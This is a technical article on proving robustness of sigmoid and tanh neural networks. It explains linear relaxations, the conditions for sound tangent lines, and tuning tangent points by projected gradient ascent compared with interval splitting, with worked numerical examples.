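# Optimizing Tangent Points versus Splitting Intervals in the Verification of Sigmoid and Tanh Networks

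## How a verifier bounds a sigmoid or tanh network

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a required property for every input in a given region. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, so an image classifier can pass every test and still misclassify an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person as one the network classifies correctly.

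Verification is difficult because of the activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network applies to the weighted sum in each neuron. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 in the same shape. Both curves are convex (bending upwards) to the left of zero and concave (bending downwards) to the right. Both functions are used in plain feedforward classifiers and in LSTMs, a family of networks for sequences.

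### The verification problem

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, state the problem in a form that most verifiers share. A function h combines the network with the property and returns a single number. The verifier must prove that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C,

where C is the region of inputs. The standard case is image robustness. Here C is a box around one image x₀, containing every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The value h(x) is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If h stays positive over the whole box, no change of size ε or less can alter the label.

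The boxes are small. Shi and colleagues used ε between 0.002 and 0.015 for sigmoid and tanh networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. The same form covers problems outside image recognition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the stability of a neural controller as the condition that one scalar is positive throughout a box of physical states.

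Finding the exact minimum of h over the box is intractable for large networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even robust verification, an easier variant of exact verification, is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Verifiers therefore compute a provable lower bound on h over the box. If the bound is positive, the property holds.

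### Replacing the curve by two lines

Most current verifiers bound sigmoid and tanh with a method that goes back to CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, enclosed each ReLU (the function max(0, z)) between two parallel lines. CROWN extended the idea to sigmoid, tanh and arctan, and allowed a neuron's upper and lower lines to have different slopes. Later verifiers use this freedom to choose better lines.

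For each neuron the verifier first needs a pre-activation interval [l, u], a range that provably contains the neuron's weighted sum z for every input in the box. On that interval it encloses the curve between two bounding lines:

s·z + t ≤ σ(z) ≤ S·z + T for every z in [l, u].

Lower-case letters refer to the lower line and capitals to the upper line. The region between the lines is the neuron's relaxation, which the verifier uses in place of the curve from this point on.

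If the interval [l, u] lies to the right of zero, the curve is concave, so the chord (the straight line through the curve's two endpoints) lies below the curve and every tangent line lies above it. The interval determines the chord, but the tangent point, where the tangent touches the curve, can be anywhere in [l, u]. If the interval lies to the left of zero, the chord is the upper line and the tangent is the lower one. If the interval contains zero, the chord may cross the curve, and only some tangent lines are sound.

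### The backward pass

With the lines in place, bound propagation turns them into a bound on h by working from the output back to the input. Suppose that the verifier already has a linear lower bound on h in terms of the outputs y of some activation layer:

h(x) ≥ A·y + c.

A is a row of coefficients, one per neuron, and c is a constant. At the last layer the statement is exact, because the output is a weighted sum of the final activations. To move back through the activation, the verifier replaces each y by a line in z, and the sign of the coefficient decides which one. A positive coefficient calls for the lower line, since putting something smaller in place of y can only lower the sum. A negative coefficient reverses the inequality and calls for the upper line. If A⁺ holds the positive entries of A (with zeros elsewhere) and A⁻ the negative ones, the new coefficients B and the new constant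 c′ are, neuron by neuron,

B = A⁺·s + A⁻·S

c′ = c + (A⁺·t + A⁻·T, summed over the neurons).

The weighted sums z are themselves linear in the outputs of the layer before, z = W·y + b, so this substitution is exact: the coefficients become B·W and the constant grows by B·b. The verifier repeats the two steps until only the input x remains, with h(x) ≥ A₀·x + c. Within the box each coordinate of x can move by at most ε, and the worst move lowers the bound by ε times the absolute value of that coordinate's coefficient. The sum of those absolute values is the 1-norm ‖A₀‖₁, which gives the final bound:

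h(x) ≥ A₀·x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c.

This last step adds no error because it computes the exact minimum of a linear function over a box. One pass takes about as long as a gradient computation, according to Li and colleagues.

A network with two inputs and two sigmoid neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Let x₀ = (2, 0) and ε = 1, so that x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1, and let

h(x) = σ(z₁) − 2σ(z₂) + 1.4, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

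Both pre-activation intervals are [0, 4], where the sigmoid is concave. A first choice is to put the second neuron's tangent point at the midpoint of its interval.

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in h | +1 | −2 |
| Line that the sign calls for | lower | upper |
| Line | chord, 0.1205·z₁ + 0.5 | tangent at 2, 0.1050·z₂ + 0.6708 |

Substituting the lines gives h(x) ≥ 0.1205·z₁ − 0.2100·z₂ + 0.5584. Substituting the definitions of z₁ and z₂ gives h(x) ≥ −0.0895·x₁ + 0.3305·x₂ + 0.5584. At x₀ the right-hand side equals 0.3794. The 1-norm of the coefficients is 0.4200, so the final bound is 0.3794 − 0.4200 = −0.041.

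Interval bound propagation, a cruder method, passes ranges forward through the network without using any lines. It would combine the lowest value of σ(z₁), 0.5, with the highest value of σ(z₂), 0.982, to get −0.064. No input produces both values, because z₁ = 0 requires x₁ = 1 and z₂ = 4 requires x₁ = 3. The backward pass gives a tighter bound because it keeps track of the inputs that neurons share.

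### Why a negative bound proves nothing

The property holds everywhere in the box despite the bound of −0.041, because the true minimum of h is 0.138, at x = (1, −1). The linear bound is lowest at a different corner, (3, −1), where the real network gives 0.317. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls such a point a spurious counterexample, which violates the property in the relaxed problem but satisfies it in the real network. A verifier that gets a bound at or below zero can therefore only report "unknown", unless a separate search finds a real input that violates the property.

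The slack is the distance between the proved bound and the true minimum, here 0.179. Part of it comes directly from the error in replacing the curves with lines. At the corner (3, −1), the first neuron's chord is 0.140 below its curve and the second neuron's tangent is 0.109 above its curve, and the coefficient −2 doubles the second error.

In deeper networks, the pre-activation intervals also loosen the bounds. In the first layer these intervals are exact, because they come from a linear function over a box. For every later layer, the verifier treats each neuron as if it were the output and runs the backward pass from there, through the relaxations of all the earlier layers. Any looseness in those relaxations widens the interval, and a wider interval forces looser lines. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with only two inputs and two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons.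 One output truly ranges over [0.127, 0.392], but the linear relaxation yields [0.039, 0.495], a range 72% wider. The paper also shows why the looseness compounds. If a neuron's input really stays within [−1, 1], the tightest upper line for an estimated interval of [−2, 2] lies above the tightest line for [−1.5, 1.5] everywhere on the true range.

The combined effect of these errors cannot be predicted from single neurons. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) reports a layer-by-layer comparison of two verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert, that choose their lines by different rules. On one network, VeriNet's intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's from the second layer to the output. On another, they became wider than DeepCert's in deeper layers. A rule that looks good on individual neurons can therefore give a looser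 bound at the output, which is the only bound that matters for verification.

### Why sigmoid and tanh are harder than ReLU

A verifier can remove slack for a ReLU network by splitting intervals at zero. The ReLU equals 0 for negative inputs and z for positive ones, so it needs no relaxation when its pre-activation interval lies wholly on one side of zero, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes. If the interval contains zero, the verifier can cut it there and treat the two halves as separate cases, in each of which the neuron is exactly linear. A network has finitely many neurons, so the process ends after finitely many cuts, when every case is a linear problem without any relaxation. The method is slow because the number of cases can double with each cut.

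Sigmoid and tanh have no such point. Wherever the verifier cuts the interval, both pieces are still curved, so the lines that bound each piece still have a gap between them. In the example above, the chord on [0, 4] misses the curve by 0.140 at the midpoint. After a cut at 2, the gap at the midpoint is 0.041 on the left piece and 0.021 on the right. More cuts shrink these gaps but never close them. The verifier must also choose where to cut, because the curve bends on both sides of zero and cutting there does not make the bounds exact.

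But smooth activations leave more freedom in choosing the lines. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, the tightest upper line is fixed and only the slope of the lower line can vary, between 0 and 1. For the sigmoid, both lines are often adjustable, as LeCates and Wu (2026) point out in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. The same trade-off applies to newer smooth activations such as GELU, used in GPT-2, BERT and Vision Transformers, and Swish, used in LLaMA. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes their adjustable lines as hard to construct by hand.

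### Two ways to reduce the slack

If a verifier's first bound is too low to prove the property, it can tune the lines or split the intervals. Tuning keeps the intervals fixed and moves each tangent point by gradient ascent on the final bound, which produces an optimized relaxation. Splitting divides a neuron's pre-activation interval in two and bounds each resulting subproblem, called a subdomain, separately. The verifier repeats this until every subdomain has a positive bound or time runs out, a procedure known as branch and bound. Each split adds a subproblem, whereas tuning leaves only one problem to solve. In the example, moving the second neuron's tangent point from 2 to about 2.68 raises the bound from −0.041 to 0.110, which proves the property without a split. This is the best bound any choice of lines can give, though the true minimum is 0.138. If the constant in h were 1.28 instead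 of 1.4, the true minimum would still be positive, at 0.018, but the best bound from any pair of lines would be −0.010, so tuning alone could not prove the property. How far tuning can replace splitting depends on how often this happens in real sigmoid and tanh networks.

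## Which tangent lines are sound on a given interval

In the example above, the verifier could move the second neuron's tangent point freely because the interval, [0, 4], lies to the right of zero. When an interval contains zero, some tangent lines cut through the curve, and a verifier that used one could "prove" a false property. The verifier therefore has to find out which tangent points are sound before tuning them.

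The rules are the same for sigmoid and tanh, so σ stands for either function here. The tangent at a point d is the line

σ(d) + σ′(d)·(z − d),

where σ′(d) is the slope of the curve at d. The single number d fixes both the slope, σ′(d), and the intercept, σ(d) − σ′(d)·d.

### Intervals on one side of zero

On these intervals, one line is the chord and the other can be the tangent at any point d from l to u. The chord needs no tuning because no sound line improves on it. If l ≥ 0, the chord is the lower line. Any other sound lower line must be at or below the curve at both endpoints, where the chord meets the curve, so it can't be higher than the chord anywhere between them. The same argument applies to the upper line if u ≤ 0.

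*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) defines a bounding line as tightest if no other sound line is closer to the curve everywhere inside the interval. On an all-positive interval, the chord is the only tightest lower line, but every tangent is a tightest upper line. Any two tangents at different points cross, so each is closer to the curve on one part of the interval. Only the upper line therefore has a tangent point to tune.

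### Intervals that contain zero

Take the upper line first, with l < 0 < u. Its tangent point d must lie to the right of zero, because a tangent drawn on the convex left half runs below the curve near the point where it touches. On [0, u] the curve is concave, so the tangent at d is above it there. On [l, 0] the curve is convex, which makes the gap between line and curve a concave function of z. A concave function on an interval takes its lowest value at one of the two ends. At 0 the gap cannot be negative, since the line is already above the curve there, so only the other end can fail. The tangent at d is a sound upper line exactly when it passes on or above the curve at l:

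σ(d) + σ′(d)·(l − d) ≥ σ(l).

The left side is the height of the tangent at l. As d moves right from zero, the tangent flattens and this height keeps rising. At d = 0 the height is below σ(l), because the curve to the left of zero lies above its tangent at zero. For large d it approaches the curve's upper asymptote, which is above σ(l). The height therefore equals σ(l) at exactly one point, the limit tangent point. Lyu and colleagues write it l_d, because its tangent line passes through the curve at the left endpoint l. The sound tangents are those taken at l_d or to its right.

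If l_d falls inside the interval, the upper line can touch the curve anywhere from l_d to u. If l_d lies beyond u, no tangent point in the interval is sound, and the upper line is the chord. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified but Private* that the slope of the line from the curve's left endpoint to its point at t increases as t moves right, up to l_d, and decreases afterwards. When u comes before l_d, the chord is therefore steeper than the line to any earlier point, so all those points lie below the chord and it is a sound upper bound.

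A verifier can distinguish the two cases without computing l_d. The tangent at u is the highest at l, so if it is too low there, so is every other tangent in the interval. The conditions for the lower line follow by reflection. Its limit tangent point, u_d, lies to the left of zero, and the tangent there meets the curve at the right endpoint u. The table gives the conditions of Lyu and colleagues in this form.

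| Interval | Side | Condition | Sound choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ l < u | Upper | none | tangent at any d in [l, u] |
| 0 ≤ l < u | Lower | none | chord |
| l < u ≤ 0 | Upper | none | chord |
| l < u ≤ 0 | Lower | none | tangent at any d in [l, u] |
| l < 0 < u | Upper | σ(u) + σ′(u)(l − u) ≥ σ(l) | tangent at any d in [l_d, u] |
| l < 0 < u | Upper | otherwise | chord |
| l < 0 < u | Lower | σ(l) + σ′(l)(u − l) ≤ σ(u) | tangent at any d in [l, u_d] |
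| l < 0 < u | Lower | otherwise | chord |

The chord cannot be the only choice for both the upper and lower bounds, because it would then have to lie both above and below the same curve. Every neuron whose interval has nonzero width therefore has at least one adjustable tangent line, and some neurons whose intervals straddle zero have two.

On [−2, 2], tanh has sound tangent lines both below and above the curve. The tangent at −2 has slope 0.0707 and reaches −0.681 at z = 2, where the curve is at 0.964, so the condition for the lower line holds. The lower tangent point can be anywhere from −2 to u_d ≈ −0.770. The tangent at u_d is approximately 0.5816·z − 0.199 and meets the curve again at z = 2. By symmetry, the upper tangent point can be anywhere from 0.770 to 2.

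If the interval shrinks to [−2, 0.5], l_d is still 0.770 because the left endpoint has not moved. This point is now outside the interval, so the upper line is fixed as the chord. The lower line's tangent point can still be anywhere from −2 to about −0.244.

### Why one number per line is enough

A line has a slope and an intercept, but a verifier needs to tune only the slope. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with all slopes fixed, lowering the intercept of an upper line or raising that of a lower line never worsens the final bound. The best upper line for a given slope is therefore the one lowered until it touches the curve.

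Upper and lower lines that touch the curve only at an endpoint of the interval, crossing it there at an angle, are also sound. Lyu and colleagues leave them out to simplify the implementation and keep only the tightest lines. They note that this restriction is unnecessary and that searching the larger set should give even better bounds. The chord has no adjustable parameter partly because of this choice.

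### Finding the limit tangent point

The equation for l_d or u_d contains both d and exponentials of d, and it has no closed-form solution. But the height of the tangent at the far endpoint increases monotonically with d, so binary search can find the solution. CROWN used this method in 2018.

The search for u_d for tanh on [−2, 2] starts with the bracket [−2, 0], since the tangent at −2 is sound and the tangent at 0 is not. Each step computes the height at z = 2 of the tangent at the bracket's midpoint. If the height is at most tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, the tangent is sound and the midpoint replaces the left end of the bracket. Otherwise, the line cuts through the curve and the midpoint replaces the right end.

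| Tangent point tried | Slope | Height of the line at z = 2 | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4200 | 0.498 | yes |
| −0.5 | 0.7864 | 1.504 | no |
| −0.75 | 0.5966 | 1.005 | no |
| −0.875 | 0.5045 | 0.747 | yes |
| −0.8125 | 0.5498 | 0.875 | yes |

After these five steps, u_d lies between −0.8125 and −0.75. Each further step halves the bracket, and twenty steps in all narrow it to a width of about two millionths. The search should return the left end, which is known to be sound, because the midpoint of the last bracket might be slightly past the limit, and its line would then cross the curve near z = 2.

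*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification methods, notes that the search adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time. It also points to DeepZ, an earlier verifier whose bounds for sigmoid and tanh require no tangent search. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) give a faster alternative to halving in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*. They replace the sigmoid near the current guess with a quadratic, use the quadratic formula to find the tangent through the endpoint, and repeat from the new point. In their illustration, the second step is already very close to the answer.

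Checking a given line is easier than finding a sound one. The gap between a line and the curve can reach its lowest value only at an endpoint of the interval or at a point where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, one on each side of zero, so it is enough to check the gap at no more than four points. For the lower line 0.5816·z − 0.199 for tanh on [−2, 2], the four points are −2, −0.770, 0.770 and 2, and the gaps are 0.398, 0, 0.398 and 0. None of the gaps is negative, so the line is sound.

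Zhong and colleagues built their system, PANDA, on this test. PANDA produces a cryptographic proof that a network is robust without revealing its weights. Each operation inside the proof takes a lot of computation, so PANDA searches for the lines outside the proof and only checks them inside it.

### Using the slope as the parameter

A verifier can also store the slope of each line and compute the intercept from it. Chevalier and colleagues do this for the sigmoid in a method they call α-sig. The slope of the sigmoid at z is

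σ′(z) = 1/(e^z + e^(−z) + 2) = 1/(2·cosh z + 2).

Setting this equal to a chosen slope S gives cosh z = 1/(2S) − 1, which has two solutions of opposite sign:

z = ±cosh⁻¹(1/(2S) − 1).

The upper line touches the curve at the positive solution and the lower line at the negative one. If d is the chosen solution, the intercept is σ(d) − S·d. In the example from the previous section, a slope of 0.1050 gives cosh d = 3.762, so d = 2 and the intercept is 0.6708, which is the line in that section's table. A small change in S changes the intercept by −d times as much, so the line pivots around the point where it touches the curve.

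Parameterizing by tangent point and by slope describes the same set of lines. To the right of zero the slope falls as d rises, so the range of tangent points [l_d, u] corresponds to slopes from σ′(u) to σ′(l_d). For the lower line of tanh on [−2, 2], the slopes run from 0.0707 to 0.5816. The verifier still needs the limit tangent point, because it sets the steepest allowed slope. When only the chord is sound, the chord's slope is the only one allowed, and the verifier must also take the intercept from the chord because the cosh⁻¹ formula applies only to tangents.

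The inequality that Chevalier and colleagues print for detecting the chord case appears to mistakenly use the inputs l and u in some places where the outputs σ(l) and σ(u) belong. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the printed condition for the upper line could never hold. The table above gives the correct conditions.

Kern and colleagues avoid the cases. Their method, SLiR, starts from a slope m and shifts the line until it is sound. For an upper line the intercept is the largest value of σ(z) − m·z on the interval, and for a lower line it is the smallest. Either value can occur only at l, at u or where the curve has slope m. For tanh, the points with slope m are ±artanh(√(1 − m)), though the paper prints arctan, apparently by mistake. The verifier therefore evaluates σ(z) − m·z at no more than four points and takes the largest or smallest result.

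In the search above, the tangent at −0.5, with slope 0.7864, was unsound on [−2, 2]. SLiR would keep that slope and lower the intercept from −0.069 to −0.609, which gives a sound line through the curve at z = 2. This line is loose, because the tangent at u_d passes through the same point with a gentler slope and is therefore higher everywhere to the left. To avoid such lines, Kern and colleagues restrict the slope to a range derived from the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it. The method helps most with functions such as GELU, where the list of cases is longer.

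### Why an unfinished search still gives a proof

Every tangent point in the allowed range gives a line on the correct side of the curve, and bound propagation turns any set of sound lines into a true lower bound on h. So the bound is valid for every combination of tangent points across the network, and only its tightness varies. A verifier that tunes the points by gradient ascent can stop after any number of steps, including none, and report its current bound without finding the best combination or knowing how far away it is. Chevalier and colleagues point out that the same is true of slopes. Their method clips every slope back into its range after each step, which is enough to keep the bound valid.

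Some other methods for building tight relaxations fit a line to sampled points of the curve and then call a solver to confirm that the line is sound. Because this confirms only that one line, Kern and colleagues observe, a verifier that changed the slope would have to repeat the check for every neuron at every step, and tuning would take too much computation. Adjustable tangent lines avoid this because the verifier computes the range of sound tangent points only once for each interval.

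The guarantee also depends on proving that the neuron's input stays within [l, u], because a line that is sound on that interval may be on the wrong side of the curve outside it.

### Fixed rules for choosing one line

Before verifiers optimized tangent points, they chose one for each neuron by a rule. Optimization still needs a starting point, and several rules are in use.

The least-area rule picks the line that encloses the smallest area with the curve. The area under a straight line is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the rule chooses the sound upper line that is lowest at the midpoint. On an all-positive interval this is the tangent at the midpoint, and on an interval that contains zero it is the tangent at the midpoint or at l_d, whichever is further right. VeriNet uses least area. The midpoint tangent remains common in newer work, such as the tanh relaxation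 in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

DeepCert instead picks the tangent parallel to the chord. CROWN, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, uses the midpoint on one-sided intervals and the limit tangent point whenever the interval contains zero and l_d lies inside it. CROWN's rule and the least-area rule can differ a good deal. For a sigmoid on [−1, 5], CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about 0.49, while the least-area line touches it at 2.

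All these rules measure how well a line fits one neuron. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* gives an example where the closer-fitting lines produce a looser output range. Its small network has two sigmoid neurons, both with the interval [−2, 2], and the property holds if one output stays positive. The least-area lines, whose slope is 0.204, bound that output to [−0.079, 6.073], which leaves the property undecided. Tangents at the two endpoints lie much further from the curve, but their slope is only 0.105, and they give [0.177, 5.817], which proves the property.

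The example from the previous section behaves the same way and is simple enough to show why. The table shows the second neuron's upper line on [0, 4] for four choices of tangent point.

| Choice | Tangent point | Area between line and curve | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the chord | 1.81 | 0.204 | −0.106 |
| Least area | 2.00 | 0.198 | −0.041 |
| Best for the final bound | 2.68 | 0.254 | 0.110 |
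| Right endpoint | 4.00 | 0.462 | 0.007 |

The property can be proved with the line of largest area but not with the line of smallest area. The area depends on the line's height at the midpoint, z₂ = 2. But with the midpoint tangent, the linear bound on h is lowest at the corner (3, −1) of the input box, where z₂ = 4, so the bound depends on the line's height there. Moving the tangent point right lowers the line at 4 and raises it at 2. When the tangent point reaches 2.68, the lowest corner switches to (1, −1), where z₂ = 2, and moving the tangent point further right makes the bound worse. The switch point depends on the first neuron's chord and on the weight −2, and a rule for single neurons uses neither.

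On trained networks, the choice between the better rules matters less than this example might suggest, though a poor rule still gives weaker results. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation* compared VeriNet, DeepCert and a third tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid-like networks, measuring the average perturbation size that each could prove safe. VeriNet was ahead on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, but the two never differed by more than 0.0004. RobustVerifier was behind both on every network. On the 3x50 MNIST network, the averages were 0.0077 for VeriNet, 0.0076 for DeepCert and 0.0065 for RobustVerifier.

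The competing lines in the table above cross, so their ranking can change. Lyu and colleagues found that even when one line is closer to the curve than another across the whole interval, switching to the closer line sometimes loosens the final bound. They prove that this cannot happen if the verifier uses the same set of lines for every bound it computes, both for the pre-activation intervals and for the output. But they recommend giving up that consistency, because a neuron's best tangent point for bounding one later neuron is generally not its best for another.

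*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation* constructs a rule for single neurons that is provably best for networks whose weights are all non-negative. In these networks every neuron reaches its lowest input at the same corner of the box, so a lower line that touches the curve at l adds no error to the lower bound on an output. An upper line that touches the curve at u does the same for the upper bound. Most trained networks have weights of both signs, and their neurons reach their extremes at different corners, so the verifier has to choose the tangent points jointly, by their effect on the final bound.

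## Tuning the lines by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent adjusts all the tangent points in the network together. The verifier computes the final bound from a starting set of tangent points and works out how the bound would change if each point moved slightly. It then moves every point in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats the process.

### The bound as a function of the tangent points

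Let d stand for the list of all adjustable tangent points in the network. For a given d, the backward pass produces the input coefficients A₀(d) and the constant c(d), and the final bound is

L(d) = A₀(d)·x₀ − ε‖A₀(d)‖₁ + c(d).

The verifier maximizes L(d) while keeping every tangent point in its sound range. The corresponding formula in *Fast and Complete* has a misprint. It minimizes the lower bound over the adjustable parameters, which would select the loosest bound instead of the tightest.

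A classifier with ten classes has nine such bounds, one for each wrong label. Kern and colleagues handle several properties in one run by optimizing the sum of the bounds.

Changing the lines is the only way to improve the bound as long as each neuron has one line above and one below. Lyu and colleagues prove this by showing that if the backward pass and a linear program use the same pair of lines for every neuron, the backward pass already gives the linear program's optimal value. Running a slower linear programming solver therefore cannot tighten the bound.

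### How the gradient reaches a tangent point

The backward pass consists of multiplications and additions, so a program can differentiate it automatically, as in network training. A tangent point d affects the pass through its line's slope, σ′(d), and intercept, σ(d) − σ′(d)·d. As d increases, the slope changes at the rate σ″(d), the second derivative of the curve, and the intercept at the rate −d·σ″(d). The height of the line at an input z therefore changes at the rate σ″(d)·(z − d).

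Let A be the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. Let z* be the neuron's input at the corner of the box where the linear bound is lowest, with every earlier neuron placed on its own bounding line. If the pre-activation intervals stay fixed, the derivative of the final bound is

∂L/∂d = A·σ″(d)·(z* − d).

The product A·σ″(d) is never negative. A negative coefficient needs an upper line, whose tangent point lies on the concave side, where σ″ is also negative. A positive coefficient needs a lower line, whose tangent point lies on the convex side, where σ″ is positive. Each gradient step therefore moves the tangent point towards z*, the input that currently determines the bound, and tightens the line there.

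In the two-neuron example from the first section, A = −2, d = 2 and z* = 4. Since σ″(2) is about −0.080, the derivative is (−2)·(−0.080)·(4 − 2) = 0.32, so gradient ascent moves the tangent point right. Once the tangent point passes 2.68, z* drops to 2 and the next step moves it back.

### A worked example with one neuron

The function h(x) = tanh(x) − 0.5x on [−2, 2] is the output of a network with one tanh neuron and a direct linear path from the input. The coefficient of tanh is positive, so the verifier needs a lower line, whose tangent point can be anywhere from −2 to the limit tangent point at about −0.770. With slope s and intercept t, the bound is

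h(x) ≥ (s − 0.5)·x + t ≥ t − 2·|s − 0.5|.

CROWN's rule and the least-area rule both use the limit tangent point, which gives a slope of 0.5815 and a bound of −0.362. The tangent parallel to the chord gives a bound of −0.318, and the tangent at −1 gives −0.502.

The best slope is 0.5, which belongs to the tangent at about −0.881. The two linear terms then cancel, leaving a constant bound of −0.266. This is also the true minimum of h, which occurs at x = −0.881, where the line touches the curve, so splitting the interval could not improve the result. The tuned line would prove the property tanh(x) − 0.5x + 0.3 > 0, while all three fixed rules would fail to prove it.

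For one neuron with an exact interval, the best line always gives the true minimum, but when several neurons share inputs, even the best lines usually give a bound below it.

The bound has a kink at its optimum, −0.881, so gradient ascent does not settle smoothly there. To the left of the optimum, the linear bound is lowest at x = 2, and the derivative just before the kink is 2.04. To the right, the linear bound is lowest at x = −2, and the derivative just after the kink is −0.79. Because the derivative jumps past zero, a program that stops only when the gradient is small would not stop. The table shows gradient ascent from −1 with a fixed step size of 0.1.

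| Step | Tangent point | Final bound | Derivative | Next point before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | −0.502 | 1.92 | −0.808 |
| 1 | −0.808 | −0.328 | −0.88 | −0.896 |
| 2 | −0.896 | −0.297 | 2.03 | −0.694 |
| 3 | −0.770 | −0.362 | −0.93 | −0.862 |
| 4 | −0.862 | −0.282 | −0.81 | −0.944 |

The point keeps jumping across the kink, and step 5 would lower the bound to −0.392. To handle this, the verifier can shrink the step size over time and keep the best bound so far. Since each row is a valid bound, step 2 is already enough to prove the property with the constant 0.3.

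The optimum in the two-neuron example is at a kink, where the coefficient of x₁ is zero. Kinks are common in larger networks too, because the 1-norm in L(d) has one wherever an input coefficient passes through zero, and a network that takes MNIST images has 784 of them.

### Keeping the tangent points in the sound range

After step 2 in the table, the gradient step would move the tangent point to −0.694. The tangent there reaches 1.12 at z = 2, where tanh is only 0.964, so the line would cut through the curve. The verifier therefore moves the point back to the nearest sound value, −0.770, before it computes the next bound. This correction is called projection, and the whole procedure is projected gradient ascent. Projection takes little computation because each tangent point has its own range, so the verifier can clip each point separately.

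A verifier that tunes slopes clips them in the same way. Chevalier and colleagues also tried treating slope and intercept as two separate variables and restoring the relation between them after each step. In their initial tests, this worked less well than computing the intercept from the slope and differentiating through the formula.

Kern and colleagues avoid clipping by rewriting the slope. For a range from a_min to a_max, they set

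slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ),

where σ is the sigmoid and θ can be any real number. Every value of θ then gives an allowed slope. They introduced this after seeing how unstable direct tuning of the slopes could be. On a CIFAR-10 network with an activation called AtanSq, the loss (the sum of the bounds they were trying to lower) spiked after the first step at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05. Restricting the slopes to the useful range removed most of the spike, and the sigmoid mapping made the loss improve steadily even at the higher rate. A drawback of the mapping is that σ(θ) changes very slowly near 0 and 1, so a slope that starts close to the edge of its range moves slowly.

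If the verifier also recomputes the pre-activation intervals at each tuning step, the sound ranges can change, so it must recompute the sound range for every neuron.

### Why deeper networks make the problem non-convex

With one layer of activations, the bound is concave in the slopes, so every local maximum is global and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor one. The bound is concave because the coefficients A₀ are linear in the slopes, subtracting a 1-norm preserves concavity, and the best intercept for each slope contributes a concave term. Describing the same lines by their tangent points instead of their slopes does not create new local maxima.

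Lyu and colleagues prove that the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, counting the output layer. With two or more layers of activations, the backward pass multiplies slopes from different layers. A product such as s₁·s₂ curves upwards if both slopes grow together and downwards if one grows while the other shrinks, so it is neither concave nor convex. Changing a later slope can also flip the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient, and the verifier must then swap that neuron's lower line for its upper line. Chevalier and colleagues therefore recompute all the signs at every step.

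The pre-activation intervals are another source of non-convexity, because they depend on the lines in earlier layers and determine the lines available in later ones. *Fast and Complete* uses this dependence to tighten the bound by passing gradients through the intervals as well as the lines, so changing an early neuron's lines can narrow a later interval and allow better lines there. A linear program can't do this, because the problem stops being linear once the interval endpoints become variables.

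*Fast and Complete* compared the two approaches on one ReLU example. A linear program with the initial intervals gave a much tighter bound than the untuned backward pass, but tuning quickly made the backward pass tighter than the linear program. A new linear program built with the tuned intervals was slightly tighter still, so tuning had achieved most of the available improvement.

Because the problem is non-convex, gradient ascent may end at a local maximum. It is not well established how often this happens in sigmoid networks. Chevalier and colleagues report smooth convergence to what appears to be a global maximum, and cite earlier work that found bad local optima to be rare in a related class of problems. However, they tested randomly generated networks and did not compare the results with known optima.

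### Separate lines for each target neuron

The best tangent point for bounding one later neuron is generally not the best for another, so the verifier should choose its lines separately for each target, the neuron it is currently bounding.

Suppose the tanh neuron on [−2, 2] feeds two later neurons, whose inputs are tanh(x) − 0.5x and tanh(x) − 0.2x. The best lower line for the first has slope 0.5 and gives a lower bound of −0.266. The best for the second has slope 0.2, is tangent at about x = −1.444, and gives −0.606. Both bounds equal the exact minimum. Using the first line for both neurons would lower the second bound to −0.866, and using the second line for both would lower the first to −1.206. Any slope between 0.2 and 0.5 loosens both bounds.

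Lyu and colleagues therefore tune a separate set of lines for each target, which is safe because each backward pass is a valid proof on its own. This requires many parameters, since each pair of an earlier and a later hidden neuron has its own tangent points. A network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons has 3.75 million such pairs. On their widest networks, they optimized target neurons in groups, using a setting that gives looser bounds but runs faster.

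### Fastened CROWN and its experiments

Fastened CROWN, introduced by Lyu and colleagues in 2019, was an early version of this approach for sigmoid and tanh. It replaces CROWN's fixed tangent points with adjustable ones and tunes them by projected gradient steps, one target at a time, to maximize the lower bound and minimize the upper bound of each neuron.

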